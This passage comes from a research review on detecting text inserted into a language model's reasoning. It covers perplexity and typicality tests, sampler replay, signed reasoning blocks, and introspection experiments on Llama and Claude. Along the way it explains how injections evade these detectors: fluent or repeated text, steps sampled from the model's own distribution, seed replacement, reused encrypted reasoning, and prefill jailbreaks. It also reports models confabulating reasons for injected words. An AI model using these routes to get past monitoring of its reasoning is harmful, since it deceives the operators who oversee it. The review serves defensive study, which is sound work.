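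The researchers then added low perplexity to the optimiser's objective. The resulting prompts nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter and sometimes passed the windowed one. But the optimiser could not find strings that both had low perplexity and overcame the model's refusals.

However, attackers can also write injections in ordinary language. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a filter for malicious instructions hidden in material that the model retrieves, such as emails. The filter worked very well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produced ordinary language. The report also warns that one threshold and window size may not suit every topic. The filter needs little extra computation, because a model already calculates the necessary probabilities as it processes text.

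Malicious text can even have lower perplexity than clean text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) compared 100 malicious documents with 100 clean ones, using GPT-2 to calculate perplexity. The malicious documents had higher perplexity at first, but when the researchers repeated the malicious text within a document, its perplexity fell to 14.4, below the clean average, because language models quickly learn to expect repetition. The researchers concluded that a perplexity filter was inadequate as a primary defence against their attack.

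Injected reasoning has to be coherent to steer the model, so it will usually resemble the readable attacks that these filters miss. Subtracting entropy corrects for difficult topics but doesn't solve the problem of detecting fluent injections.

### Unfamiliar data with high likelihood

The same problem occurs in a more surprising form in image models. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) examined models that assign a likelihood to a picture. A model trained on photographs of things such as frogs, horses, ships and trucks (CIFAR-10) gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers (SVHN) than to CIFAR-10 photographs, even though it never generated a house number.

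According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), this happens particularly when the unfamiliar data are "simpler" than the training data. The formula for expected excess gives the same result, because simple data have a low *H*(*q*), which can outweigh the divergence.

A model's most likely output is often one it would hardly ever produce. Suppose a text has a hundred positions like the one after "absolutely". The most likely sequence has "right" in all of them, but its probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Nearly all samples contain some "wrong"s, usually around ten. A long sample almost always belongs to the typical set, which is the set of sequences whose average surprisal is close to the entropy.

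Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test. It accepts a batch of data only if the average surprisal is within a set distance of the entropy in either direction:

|average surprisal − *H*(*p*)| ≤ *ε*

The researchers set *ε* by repeatedly drawing batches from real data held out of training. The test detected unfamiliar data in several cases where likelihood had failed, but for the same pair of datasets, the results varied drastically between types of model.

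The equivalent for a chain of thought is to raise an alarm for very low scores as well as very high ones. The text with "right" in all hundred positions has a score of −3.3, so a two-sided test with a threshold of 3 would catch it. But each clean step can now fail in two ways, which raises the share of clean chains that trigger an alarm from 24% to about 42%. Repetitive text may still go undetected, because once the model assigns the repetition a high probability, the entropy falls along with the surprisal.

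Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the test will miss a foreign source whose typical set lies inside the model's own, and that this risk is greater for models with higher entropy. An intruder can also deliberately balance the average surprisal. A false digit with 5 nats of excess surprisal would go unnoticed if the other 20 tokens in the sentence each had surprisal 0.25 nats below the entropy.

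### Text the model would have written

Neither kind of threshold helps if the intruder samples the step from the model's own distribution, because *q* then equals *p* and the text contains no statistical trace of its source.

An intruder can steer the model toward a particular result while leaving little evidence in the text. Suppose the intruder has a copy of the model, generates ten possible next steps, and inserts the most misleading one. This procedure is at most ten times as likely as the model to produce any given step, so even a detector designed for it could get at most ten-to-one evidence from the text, however long the step was. If intruders wrote one step in a thousand, the strongest possible evidence would raise the probability of an injection to only about 1%.

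### Replaying the sampler

A record of the random draws gets around this limit. A starting number, the seed, determines all of the sampler's random numbers. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) use a recorded seed in *DiFR* to check which token the sampler should have chosen. They designed this method, Token-DiFR, to check whether companies serving a model run it as advertised, but the same calculation can test authorship.

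Many sampling programs use the Gumbel-Max procedure. The network gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit. For each token, the sampler multiplies a random number by the temperature and adds the result to the logit. It then chooses the token with the highest total. To check the choice, a verifier runs the text through the same model, regenerates the random numbers from the seed, and subtracts the total for the token in the text from the highest total. The difference is zero if the sampler should have drawn that token.

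In the "absolutely" example at a temperature of 1, the logits could be −0.105 for "right" and −2.303 for "wrong". If the seed produces random numbers of 0.2 and 0.5, adding them to the logits gives totals of 0.095 and −1.803, so the sampler must have drawn "right". If the text contains "wrong" instead, its total is 1.898 below the highest. If another seed produces −0.8 and 2.1, the totals are −0.905 and −0.203, and the sampler must have drawn "wrong". The surprisal of "wrong" is the same with either seed, but replaying the sampler shows that only the second seed could have produced it.

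In an exact replay, an inserted step passes only if the recorded seed would have produced the same tokens. The chance of that is the probability the model assigned to the step. For a step of 25 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.325 nats, the chance is about 1 in 3,400.

In practice, replays are not exact, because different hardware and software introduce small rounding differences. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched. An untampered chain of 1,000 tokens could therefore contain up to about 20 mismatches, so a verifier cannot treat every mismatch as tampering. Mismatches caused by rounding should mostly be near ties with small gaps, while a foreign token will often leave a large gap.

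The experiments covered three models and several deliberate faults. For one fault that bears directly on authorship, the researchers generated text with the right model and settings but the wrong seed. This text comes from the model's own distribution, so its token probabilities should not reveal the fault. Token-DiFR detected it with high accuracy after 100 to 500 tokens, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

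Another fault, which resembled scattered insertions, made the sampler ignore the model's probabilities on 1% of tokens and pick at random from the 2 or 32 most likely tokens. Token-DiFR detected both versions in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, where benign hardware differences were larger, the average gap did not reveal the 2-token version, but scores that gave more weight to rare, large gaps did. A single injected step would also produce a few large gaps, so an operator should probably use such a score, but the researchers did not test single steps.

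They also showed that average surprisal is easy to manipulate. They adjusted the temperature of a degraded version of Llama 3.1 8B until its average surprisal matched the original's. The accuracy of surprisal-based detectors fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR remained accurate.

### What a replay costs and whom it trusts

A replay adds no computation while the model is generating text, but checking every chain afterwards would add roughly 20% to 33%. The verifier processes the whole chain at once, which is typically three to five times faster than generating it. It needs the model's weights, the sampling program and the seed, so a company can check its own closed model this way but its customers cannot.

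The seed also has to be fixed before generation and kept inaccessible to the intruder. An intruder who could replace it afterwards could try seeds until one produced the bad step they wanted. If the model takes that step one time in ten, this would take about ten attempts.

Recording activations instead of seeds can show that a model processed a text, but it does not prove that the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues also tested compressed fingerprints of the network's activations, which revealed a cruder version of a model from just two tokens. But anyone with the model can obtain perfect fingerprints for foreign text by running that text through it.

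Several systems try to remove rounding differences so that a replay matches exactly. *EigenAI* (2026) records the seed and fixes the order of calculations. In 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of processor, the outputs and logits matched every time. A different type of processor changed the logits by about one part in ten million, so the verifier needs matching hardware. *CoRun* (2026) obtained identical tokens and probabilities whether a server handled a request alone or with 31 others, although the test generated at most 8 tokens per request. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text normally, replays recent tokens in fixed-size windows, and goes back to correct any mismatch before releasing the tokens to the user.

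Outsiders without the weights need proof from the provider. Cryptographic proofs of the full calculation exist, but Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the computation by proving only a random sample. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model and logs the logits, at about 1 kilobyte per token. An auditor poses as an ordinary user, then demands a proof for the answers it received. This can expose a provider that cheats regularly, but it would miss most isolated injections because the auditor never examines most chains.

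### Signed reasoning blocks

Providers that keep reasoning secret already attach a simpler kind of record, such as the signature on Claude's reasoning, which contains an encrypted copy of that reasoning. When the interface hides the readable text, the server uses the encrypted copy and ignores anything the caller types into the visible field. OpenAI's *websocket events* describes a similar encrypted copy for conversations OpenAI does not store.

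*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a 2026 blog post by a cryptographer, tested how much these copies protect. Every attempt to alter the encrypted data produced an error. The post concludes that Anthropic's "signature" is probably authenticated encryption, which makes text unreadable and reveals any change to it. Only someone with the secret key can check it, so callers have to trust the provider's answer.

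Both companies' servers did accept unaltered blocks from old conversations in new ones, even across accounts. In one test, an OpenAI model reasoned about a number on one account, and the number appeared in a conversation on another account after the author inserted the block there. An intruder who could insert data into an application's messages could therefore supply reasoning that the model had written in a different conversation. According to an August update to the post, other researchers had built a working attack from this idea.

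Anthropic's later check of the preceding context closes much of this gap. Anthropic applies it to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four other models only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Some models also reject reasoning from unlinked accounts. If the context has changed, the server returns an error or, if the developer prefers, removes the affected reasoning and continues. Removal can make later answers considerably longer, because Claude works without its earlier reasoning.

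Google's *Thought signatures* explains that Gemini 3 models return an error if a function call (the model's request to use an outside tool) lacks a required signature. But developers sometimes need to include calls from another model, which have no signature, so Google provides a setting that skips the check. Google advises using this setting only as a last resort because it harms performance. An intruder who controls the request could presumably use it too.

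Checking a signature takes almost no compute and can reveal a one-character change that no statistical test would detect. But it shows only that the text hasn't changed since the server signed it. If an intruder changed a token on the server before signing, the signature would still be valid, but a replay could reveal the change.

A valid signature also cannot show what influenced the reasoning. When developers delete injected text from a conversation, Anthropic tells them to delete every reasoning block that follows it too. Those blocks would fail the context check after the deletion, but they are also worth removing because Claude wrote them after reading the injected text and may have built on it.

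## How Llama 3.1 responds to text it did not write

An outside program can use a network's probabilities to calculate how surprising a text is, whether or not the network itself uses that information. G. and Lindsey investigated whether networks do use it. They worked mainly with the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1, an open model that Meta released in 2024, and found two responses to text the model did not write. Llama is less certain of what comes next when it reads another model's answer than its own. When asked, it can also often tell that the opening of its reply came from elsewhere. The two responses seem to rely on different mechanisms.

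### Entropy on own and foreign answers

The main experiment used five instruction-tuned models (models trained to answer requests): Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B, DeepSeek 67B and Yi 1.5 34B. Each answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work and what causes earthquakes. Every model then read all five sets of answers, placed in the assistant's turn as if it had written them, while the researchers recorded its entropy at each token.

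Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. The crossed design therefore excludes the explanation that Llama's answers were easier to predict, because all five models should then have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers. The base version of Llama, which has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant, had nearly the same entropy on all the answers.

In ordinary chat, Llama's median entropy on its own replies was 0.02 nats, compared with 1.74 nats on web text. But the web text differed from the replies in format and subject as well as author. When models of about Llama's size read their own and other models' answers in the same format, the average difference was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token.

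A model can respond differently to its own text and to text it did not write without representing who wrote either. Its own answers consist mostly of words to which it assigned high probability, and they lead to the kind of text that training has made it predict with confidence.

Entropy alone is also harder to turn into a test than surprisal minus entropy, which averages zero on a model's own text whatever the subject. Average entropy depends on the kind of step, whoever wrote it. It is low for copying a number and high for choosing a method, so an operator would have to know the normal level for each kind of step.

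### Effects of size, training and role

G. and Lindsey repeated the comparison with eleven models in four size classes. At about 2 billion parameters, models had roughly the same entropy on their own text as on other models' text, or slightly higher. The gap grew with each size class, up to the largest at about 70 billion.

They also tested OLMo-3 32B, an open model whose developers published versions from successive stages of training.

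| Version | What the stage trains | Entropy on own text, compared with other models' text |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Predicting text | No clear difference |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitating example dialogues | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
| Direct preference optimisation | Favouring the better of two answers | Lower in every format |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Producing answers that a program can check | Lower in every format, by a wider margin |

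The two middle stages don't require training on text the model has just generated, yet they were enough to produce the gap. G. and Lindsey suggest a cascade in which training makes the model confident in the assistant's turn, so its own words rarely surprise it, and this lack of surprise makes it more confident still.

After the first of these stages, the gap depended on the assistant's label, which prefilled text also carries. Explicit recognition may depend on the label too, since Li and colleagues found that every model that recognised its own messages also represented the assistant's role distinctly.

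The model's instructions also affect how it responds to its own text. When all five models were told to play a pirate, each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate answers. But Llama's entropy was higher when it wrote in one role and read in another than when the roles matched. The model's own reasoning could therefore look somewhat foreign if the model rereads it under different instructions.

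The difference in surprisal shrinks as Llama reads more of the text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) describes a test in which Llama answered a question about the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant, then read the answer under ordinary assistant instructions. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprisal was two to three times as high as under the original instructions. By the eightieth token, the ratio was smaller because Llama had adapted to the voice.

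### How a surprising token affects the next prediction

G. and Lindsey looked for a representation of surprise in Llama's activations. They grouped activations at layer 21 of 80 whose latest tokens had similar surprisal, then averaged each group. The averages lay in order along a curve, so the activations contain a graded measure of surprise. This measure is probably an estimate, because layer 21 can use only the output of earlier layers from previous positions, and the network finishes its predictions in much later layers.

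The researchers then measured how surprise changes the next prediction. They gave Llama a text, recorded the entropy of its prediction, added one token and recorded the entropy again. For each text, they did this with tokens ranging from likely to unlikely. The results roughly followed a straight line:

Δ*H*/*H* ≈ *a*(*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*

Here *H* is the entropy before the added token and Δ*H* is the change in entropy afterwards. *S* is the surprisal of the added token, so *S* − *H* is how far it exceeds the average surprisal under Llama's predicted distribution. Dividing Δ*H* and *S* − *H* by *H* expresses them as proportions of the original entropy. The sensitivity, *a*, is how strongly entropy responds to excess surprisal. The intercept, *β*, is the proportional change in entropy when *S* equals *H*.

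In the earlier example, the word after "absolutely" is "right" with a probability of 0.9 and "wrong" with a probability of 0.1, so the entropy is 0.325 nats. If "wrong" appears, the excess surprise is 1.978 nats, or 6.08 times the entropy. With made-up values of *a* = 0.1 and *β* = −0.4, the proportional change is 0.1 × 6.08 − 0.4 = 0.208, so entropy rises by about 21%, to 0.393 nats. If "right" appears instead, entropy falls by about 47%, to 0.173 nats.

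| Added token | Surprisal | Next entropy if *β* = −0.4 | Next entropy if *β* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "right" | 0.105 | 0.173 | 0.303 |
| "wrong" | 2.303 | 0.393 | 0.523 |

In the experiment, *a* was similar whether Llama was about to answer a question in chat format, Llama was reading web text, or its base version was reading web text. But *β* was strongly negative in chat and close to zero in the other two conditions. Because the excess surprise of a model's own tokens averages zero, the negative *β* means that Llama's own writing makes it more certain on average in chat. This may be partly because the chat measurements were taken at the start of a reply, where the first word often determines much of what follows.

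G. and Lindsey tested whether the internal measure of surprise causes these changes. While the model ran, they moved its activations in layers 0 to 39 towards the averages for high or low surprise, a technique called steering. Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction and steering towards low surprise lowered it, although the text stayed the same. Llama's activations also contain a measure of entropy itself, but steering along its full range of 0.93 nats changed the output entropy by no more than 0.06 nats.

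This mechanism resembles a comparator, because a mismatch between the prediction and the arriving token changes later processing. But like the surprisal test, it can't distinguish the word "wrong" drawn by Llama's own sampler from the same word typed by an intruder. Higher entropy also doesn't mean that Llama has rejected the inserted word, since Llama may continue from it with less confidence.

### Asking whether a reply was prefilled

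For the experiments on explicit reports, the researchers needed text that conflicted with what Llama was going to write. They used eight questions that left the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Llama's 50 answers to each question, sampled at a temperature of 1, covered a much narrower range of topics than the base model's answers did. Its topic was largely determined before it began to write.

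G. and Lindsey paired each open question with a question of the same token length that named a topic, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They then began Llama's reply to the open question with the first few words of its answer to the haggis question ("Haggis is"). Llama's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the same words followed the haggis question. This happened in all eight subjects. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because the inserted words narrowed an otherwise wide choice.

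Next, the researchers told Llama there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the beginning of its reply. They asked it to answer the question, examine its answer for signs such as an abrupt change of style, and then judge whether the reply had been prefilled. Llama reliably detected short prefills of 4 to 15 tokens in only five of the eight subjects: food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology. In those five, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99.

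To find out what the verdict depended on, they swapped part of the key-value cache. They replaced the stored results for one question with those for its partner, while the words of the answer and the stored results for them stayed the same. They did this in both directions:

- **False alarms.** Llama answered "Think of a food" freely and normally reported that nobody had prefilled its answer. When the researchers replaced the cached question with the one about haggis, Llama reported a prefill. They could produce such false alarms in all eight subjects, though the timing of the swap mattered. A swap at the first token of the answer worked in five.
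- **Missed prefills.** Llama normally detected "Haggis is" after the open question. When the cached question was the one about haggis, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell below 0.01 in four of the five subjects tested and to 0.16 for chemical elements.

The swap could change the verdict even when it was made after Llama had finished its answer and was about to examine it. Llama therefore seems to make the comparison when it gives its verdict, using the stored question and answer, rather than simply reporting a mismatch it detected when the foreign words appeared.

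The answer's wording was the same before and after the swap, so its style alone can't explain the verdict. G. and Lindsey conclude that Llama stores an intended topic along with the question and compares the answer with that topic. This would explain why Llama flags haggis after "Think of a food", since haggis is a valid answer and conflicts only with the food Llama would have chosen. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a similar check in Claude.

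The evidence for a stored intention is inconclusive, because the swap replaces the question as well as any intention Llama formed from it. In the false-alarm case, Llama may only be detecting that an answer about pizza doesn't fit a request to describe haggis. "Haggis is" would also be an odd way to begin an answer to "Think of a food", even for someone who had chosen haggis. A cleaner test would keep the question and phrasing the same, and compare a prefill that names Llama's usual choice with one that names a different food.

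Llama's explanations for its verdicts are a poor guide to the mechanism. In one transcript, it correctly reported a prefill and gave as its reason that the first sentence was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". But the swaps reversed its verdicts without changing the tone of the text.

### Whether the verdict uses surprise

The late swaps suggest that the verdict doesn't rely on surprise registered during the answer, because they left the stored results for the answer unchanged. But Llama might still use the same internal measure of surprise when it makes the comparison afterwards.

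G. and Lindsey tested this by splitting the effect of the swap in two. At each layer, they calculated the difference between what the network retrieved from the original cache and what it retrieved from the swapped one. They then added back only the part of the difference that lay along the directions they had found for surprise and entropy, and the verdict didn't change. When they added back only the remainder, the verdict changed just as it had with the full swap. The information that reverses the verdict therefore lies outside those directions.

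This separates implicit recognition, which appears as a change in entropy, from the explicit verdict on a prefill, but not from every explicit judgement of authorship. In the companion paper, G. showed the same Llama model short news summaries and asked whether it or someone else had written them. On average, Llama gave "Me" a probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for human ones. Steering the activations towards low entropy raised both figures to about 0.99, and steering towards high entropy lowered both to about 0.05.

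Entropy can therefore influence whether Llama claims a finished text as its own, though it seems to play no part in how Llama judges a prefill. The tasks differ because the summaries appeared in the user's message and Llama had no plan to compare them with. The steering also made Llama claim or disown nearly every text, so it changed how readily Llama claimed text without improving its ability to recognise its own.

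Low entropy alone isn't enough for Llama to claim it wrote a text. It had very low entropy on famous passages it had memorised, such as the Declaration of Independence, but almost never claimed to have written them. A simple entropy threshold would classify such passages as the model's own.

### Using these signals as a defence

G. and Lindsey suggest a defence against prefill jailbreaks. The explicit verdict is the more promising signal for this defence in one respect, because it can identify fluent text that conflicts with a plan. Words inserted later can't alter the cached plan, but an attacker who can edit the question can plant a plan that matches the inserted text. For example, asking about haggis makes "Haggis is" look genuine.

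The plan in these experiments was also only a topic. An injected reasoning step will usually stay on topic and change a number or an assumption, and the experiments don't show whether Llama stores intentions that detailed. Llama was also told, before giving its verdicts, that there was a high chance of tampering and what signs to look for. A defence would need either to detect tampering without such a prompt or to run a routine check after each step.

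Newer models often fail to recognise whether they wrote a piece of text. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on text in several formats. In the format closest to a prefill, the model sees a single answer in the assistant's turn and has to say whether it is the model's original output. For each of 12 models, estimated accuracy was within 5 percentage points of chance when the other author had the same rating on a public leaderboard. Models also tended to claim better text as their own, so they might find it especially hard to recognise that a well-written injection from a stronger model isn't theirs.

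A network can contain the information needed for a correct answer and still answer poorly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, whether people or AI had written a set of German texts. Simple classifiers could use the models' activations to separate the two groups well, but the models' own answers did not separate them well and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Training one model on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts improved its answers about newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them for chat messages. Training a model to report injections could similarly fail on unfamiliar kinds of reasoning.

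An operator could read the model's activations instead of relying on its answers. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (*LLM Self-Recognition*, 2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish the model's news summaries from human ones. Without the original prompt, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.992, while perplexity was no better than chance at 0.479. With the prompt, perplexity also reached 0.992. A monitor that checks a chain of thought normally has the prompt, so activations may offer it less of an advantage over perplexity.

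Human summaries are also easier to distinguish than a similar model's reasoning. G. and Lindsey offer a hint that activations could help with the harder case too. Llama represented surprise and entropy along nearly unrelated directions depending on whether the assistant's turns were its own or came from Qwen 2.5 3B. But Qwen 2.5 3B is much smaller, so differences in style or quality might explain this.

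*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) describes a working defence against prefills that uses the network's activations from before the foreign text begins. It measures signals of harmfulness and refusal at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where the activations reflect only the request. As a harmful prefill continues, the refusal signal fades to the level of a harmless request, while the harmfulness signal remains detectable. The defence moves the refusal signal back towards a target based on the earlier measurements, which substantially reduced successful attacks on four open models.

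This design compares the network's current state with one that the prefill can't alter, as a predictive check would. But it protects the model's tendency to refuse and doesn't check whether the model wrote the text. It doesn't intervene when a request seems harmless, so it would miss a false step in a tax calculation.

The evidence from Llama also comes from much simpler conditions than reasoning models now work in. The questions were short and open-ended. The five models in the main comparison were already well behind the most capable ones and did not write a chain of thought before answering. G. and Lindsey acknowledge that they did not test agents, whose own text alternates with search results, files and other tool output.

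That gap matters because ordinary tool use also changes entropy. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao et al., 2025) reports that entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens a model writes after each tool result, and rises more after search results than after Python output. The model wrote those tokens itself, so an alarm based on high entropy could go off falsely after each tool result. The relation between entropy and tool use also depends on the software that runs the agent. *AlphaDiana* (2026) compares runs of Gemma 4 31B with different numbers of tool calls. With one program, average entropy was highest in runs with a single call. With another, among runs that ended with a wrong answer, it was highest in those with about four calls. An operator would therefore have to set the alarm separately for each combination of model, tools and software.

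## How Claude judges whether it meant a word

When G. and Lindsey swapped Llama's cached question, they replaced both the question and any plan that Llama had stored with it. An earlier experiment on Claude avoids this problem because it changes only the network's activations, not the words of the conversation. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published it in October 2025 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

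### A word that Claude did not choose

In each trial, Claude reads a line such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and has to name the word it thinks about. The experimenter prefills Claude's reply with a random word, such as "bread". The user then asks whether Claude meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude usually says it was an accident.

Lindsey then altered what Claude had represented before the reply. To get a representation of "bread", Lindsey recorded Claude's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Lindsey added the resulting vector, a list of numbers, to the activations at the positions of the line, before the forced word, using a chosen layer and strength. Claude then said more often that it had meant the word, and it invented a reason the word had come to mind. In one example, the reason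 was plausible enough that Claude gave it confidently. In the "bread" example, Claude began to explain the word, recognised that its explanation was bizarre, and backed down.

The experiment used 50 random pairs of a line and a word, and measured how often Claude disowned the word. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. If Claude claimed the word and later backed down, the answer still counted as claiming it, so the scores somewhat overstate how firmly Claude accepted forced words.

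Lindsey also added vectors for unrelated words, to test whether any disturbance to the network would make Claude more agreeable. These did not produce the same drop in disowned words. To test whether Claude accepts "bread" because the concept is active while it answers the follow-up question, Lindsey added the vector only at that question. This had no similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the forced word.

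The vector worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the network. Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, and found the largest effect in Opus 4 and 4.1 and a smaller one in many of the others. Some of the small effects may be due to chance, because Lindsey reported each model's best result across many combinations of layer and strength. If the true rate is 50%, a rate measured over 50 trials has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If 20 independent settings had no effect, the lowest of their 20 measured rates would on average be about 13 points below the true rate. Lindsey offset part of this bias by comparing each result with the stricter of two baselines.

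All of these trials used forced words, so they don't show how often Claude would disown a word it had chosen itself. The check's balanced accuracy can't be calculated without that rate.

### Why this resembles a comparator

Claude could judge whether it meant the forced word by working out from the text what it would have said, or by consulting activations it had already computed. The text was the same in every condition, so the vector's effect shows that Claude relies at least partly on those activations.

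This is the closest published analogue of a comparator in a language model. The activations from before the reply contain a prediction of what Claude will say, and Claude compares it with the outcome, the forced word, when the user asks about that word. When Lindsey changed the prediction but kept the outcome fixed, Claude often changed its answer about whether it had meant the word. A match made Claude more likely to say it had, as in the comparator account of touch.

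Lindsey suggests that attention heads could make the comparison. These components retrieve information from earlier positions in the text by matching a query, computed at the current position, against a key stored at each earlier one. If the query represents the word in the reply and the key represents the intended word, a strong match would mean that the two agree. Lindsey did not trace such a circuit in Claude.

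It is also unclear how specific the stored prediction is. Lindsey added the vector at the positions of the line, so it may have changed Claude's impression of the line without creating a plan to say "bread". If the line seemed related to bread, "bread" would be a reasonable answer. Lindsey acknowledges that Claude might consult anything between the raw text and a fully formed intention. Adding the vector only at the last position before the reply, where the network predicts the word, would test for an intention more directly.

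Under either interpretation, the check still lacks an efference copy, so if an intruder typed the word Claude was about to choose, Claude should mistake it for its own.

### A check that trusts its own record

The vector experiment also shows how the check fails. Claude treats its earlier activations as a reliable record of what it intended, so changing them can make an inserted word seem intended. Claude then justifies the word much as people in the choice-blindness experiment defended a choice they had not made. G. and Lindsey's cache swaps produced the same kind of failure in Llama. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) found that models whose belief about the user's request had been altered defended the altered belief even when warned.

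An intruder who can only write text into a conversation can't add a vector to the activations, but might get the same effect by planting a remark about bread.

A forced "bread" after a line about a painting is much easier to notice than a plausible injected reasoning step. The user in these trials also asked about one word straight after it appeared. A defence would have to check hundreds of steps with no indication of which ones might be injected.

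### Noticing a concept in the activations

Lindsey also tested whether Claude could notice the vectors themselves. This task, called concept injection, tests whether a model can report that its internal state differs from what the context would normally produce, which a predictive check on reasoning would also need to do. But concept injection changes the activations and not the text, so it doesn't measure whether a model notices words inserted into its reasoning.

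Claude reads in the prompt that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. It then has to say whether it detects one and what it is about. A trial counts as a success only if Claude gives a coherent answer, says it notices something, and names the right concept. Claude also has to report the detection before it mentions the concept, so that it can't infer the injection from its own words.

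At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. If we treat those figures as hit and correct-rejection rates, balanced accuracy is about 60%. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. A 3% rate would produce about six false alarms in a chain of 200 clean steps.

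Claude's failures depended partly on the strength of the vector. Claude usually noticed nothing when the vector was weak, and the concept dominated its answer when the vector was very strong. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, Claude described seeing a speck of dust. Sometimes Claude denied noticing anything, but the vector had clearly influenced the wording of the denial. With "ocean", it reported no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

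Claude also did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the vectors raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

The best layer for the concept-injection task was about two thirds of the way through the network, but adding vectors at that layer did not work in the forced-word experiment. Lindsey concludes that Claude probably uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. A result on concept injection therefore may not apply to how Claude judges whether it meant a word.

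### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey's scoring required Claude to detect a concept and name it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored detection and naming separately in two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama on 31.7%. Qwen named the right concept on at most 13.9% of trials and Llama on at most 12.9%.

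The models' wrong guesses depended little on which concept the researchers had injected. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both Qwen (74.8%) and Llama (21.3%). If the models had partial knowledge of the concept, their errors should have been related to it, such as sometimes guessing "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

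They tested this by removing the vector before the model began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but at later layers Qwen mentioned the injected concept much less often. Some correct answers in the original task may therefore come from the vector pushing the model to say the word. Correct names also appeared later than wrong ones. When they injected concepts at layer 35, Qwen named the right concept after about 43 words on average and a wrong one after about 12.

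In another variation, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's earlier "Ok." with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." When no vector was injected, this strange reply did not lead either model to report an injected thought. When a vector was injected, the word helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. The researchers did not ask who had written "Bread.", so this did not test prefill detection. But it does show that a model can report changes in its activations without treating an odd word in its own turn as evidence of such a change.

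*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found more information about the injected content. The researchers added a vector while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it and asked about the injection in the next turn. The model could learn about the vector only from its cached results. The researchers used a layer near the end of the network to read the model's guesses about which of nine concepts they had injected.

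Mutual information measures, in bits, how much the guesses reduce uncertainty about the true concept. With nine equally likely concepts, perfect guesses would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and random guesses would give none. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits. The model identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread".

Lederman and Mahowald reply that the cache may preserve a vector's effects without the model recognising them. A trace of "programming" could make the word a more likely answer even if the model doesn't use that trace to decide whether an injection occurred. Both sets of results are consistent with this explanation.

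Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that detection depended heavily on the prompt. By default, the probability that Qwen would say "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, those probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. The same document reduced Llama 3.3 70B's balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is below chance. An operator would therefore have to test the wording of any such question on each model.

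### A circuit that appears after post-training

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of a network that produce these reports. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and used a separately trained approximation of its layers to split its activity into features. These are patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts or kinds of text.

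Macar and colleagues found that detection has two stages. Features in the layers soon after the injection, called evidence carriers, respond more strongly as the vector gets stronger, and different concepts activate different ones. Later features, called gates, push the model to answer "No" when nothing unusual has happened. The evidence carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to report that it has detected something.

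When the researchers returned the gates to their normal values during injected trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected trials into normal trials made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time, although there was no vector. The gates therefore influence the report directly, and an error in them can produce a false alarm when there is no change to detect.

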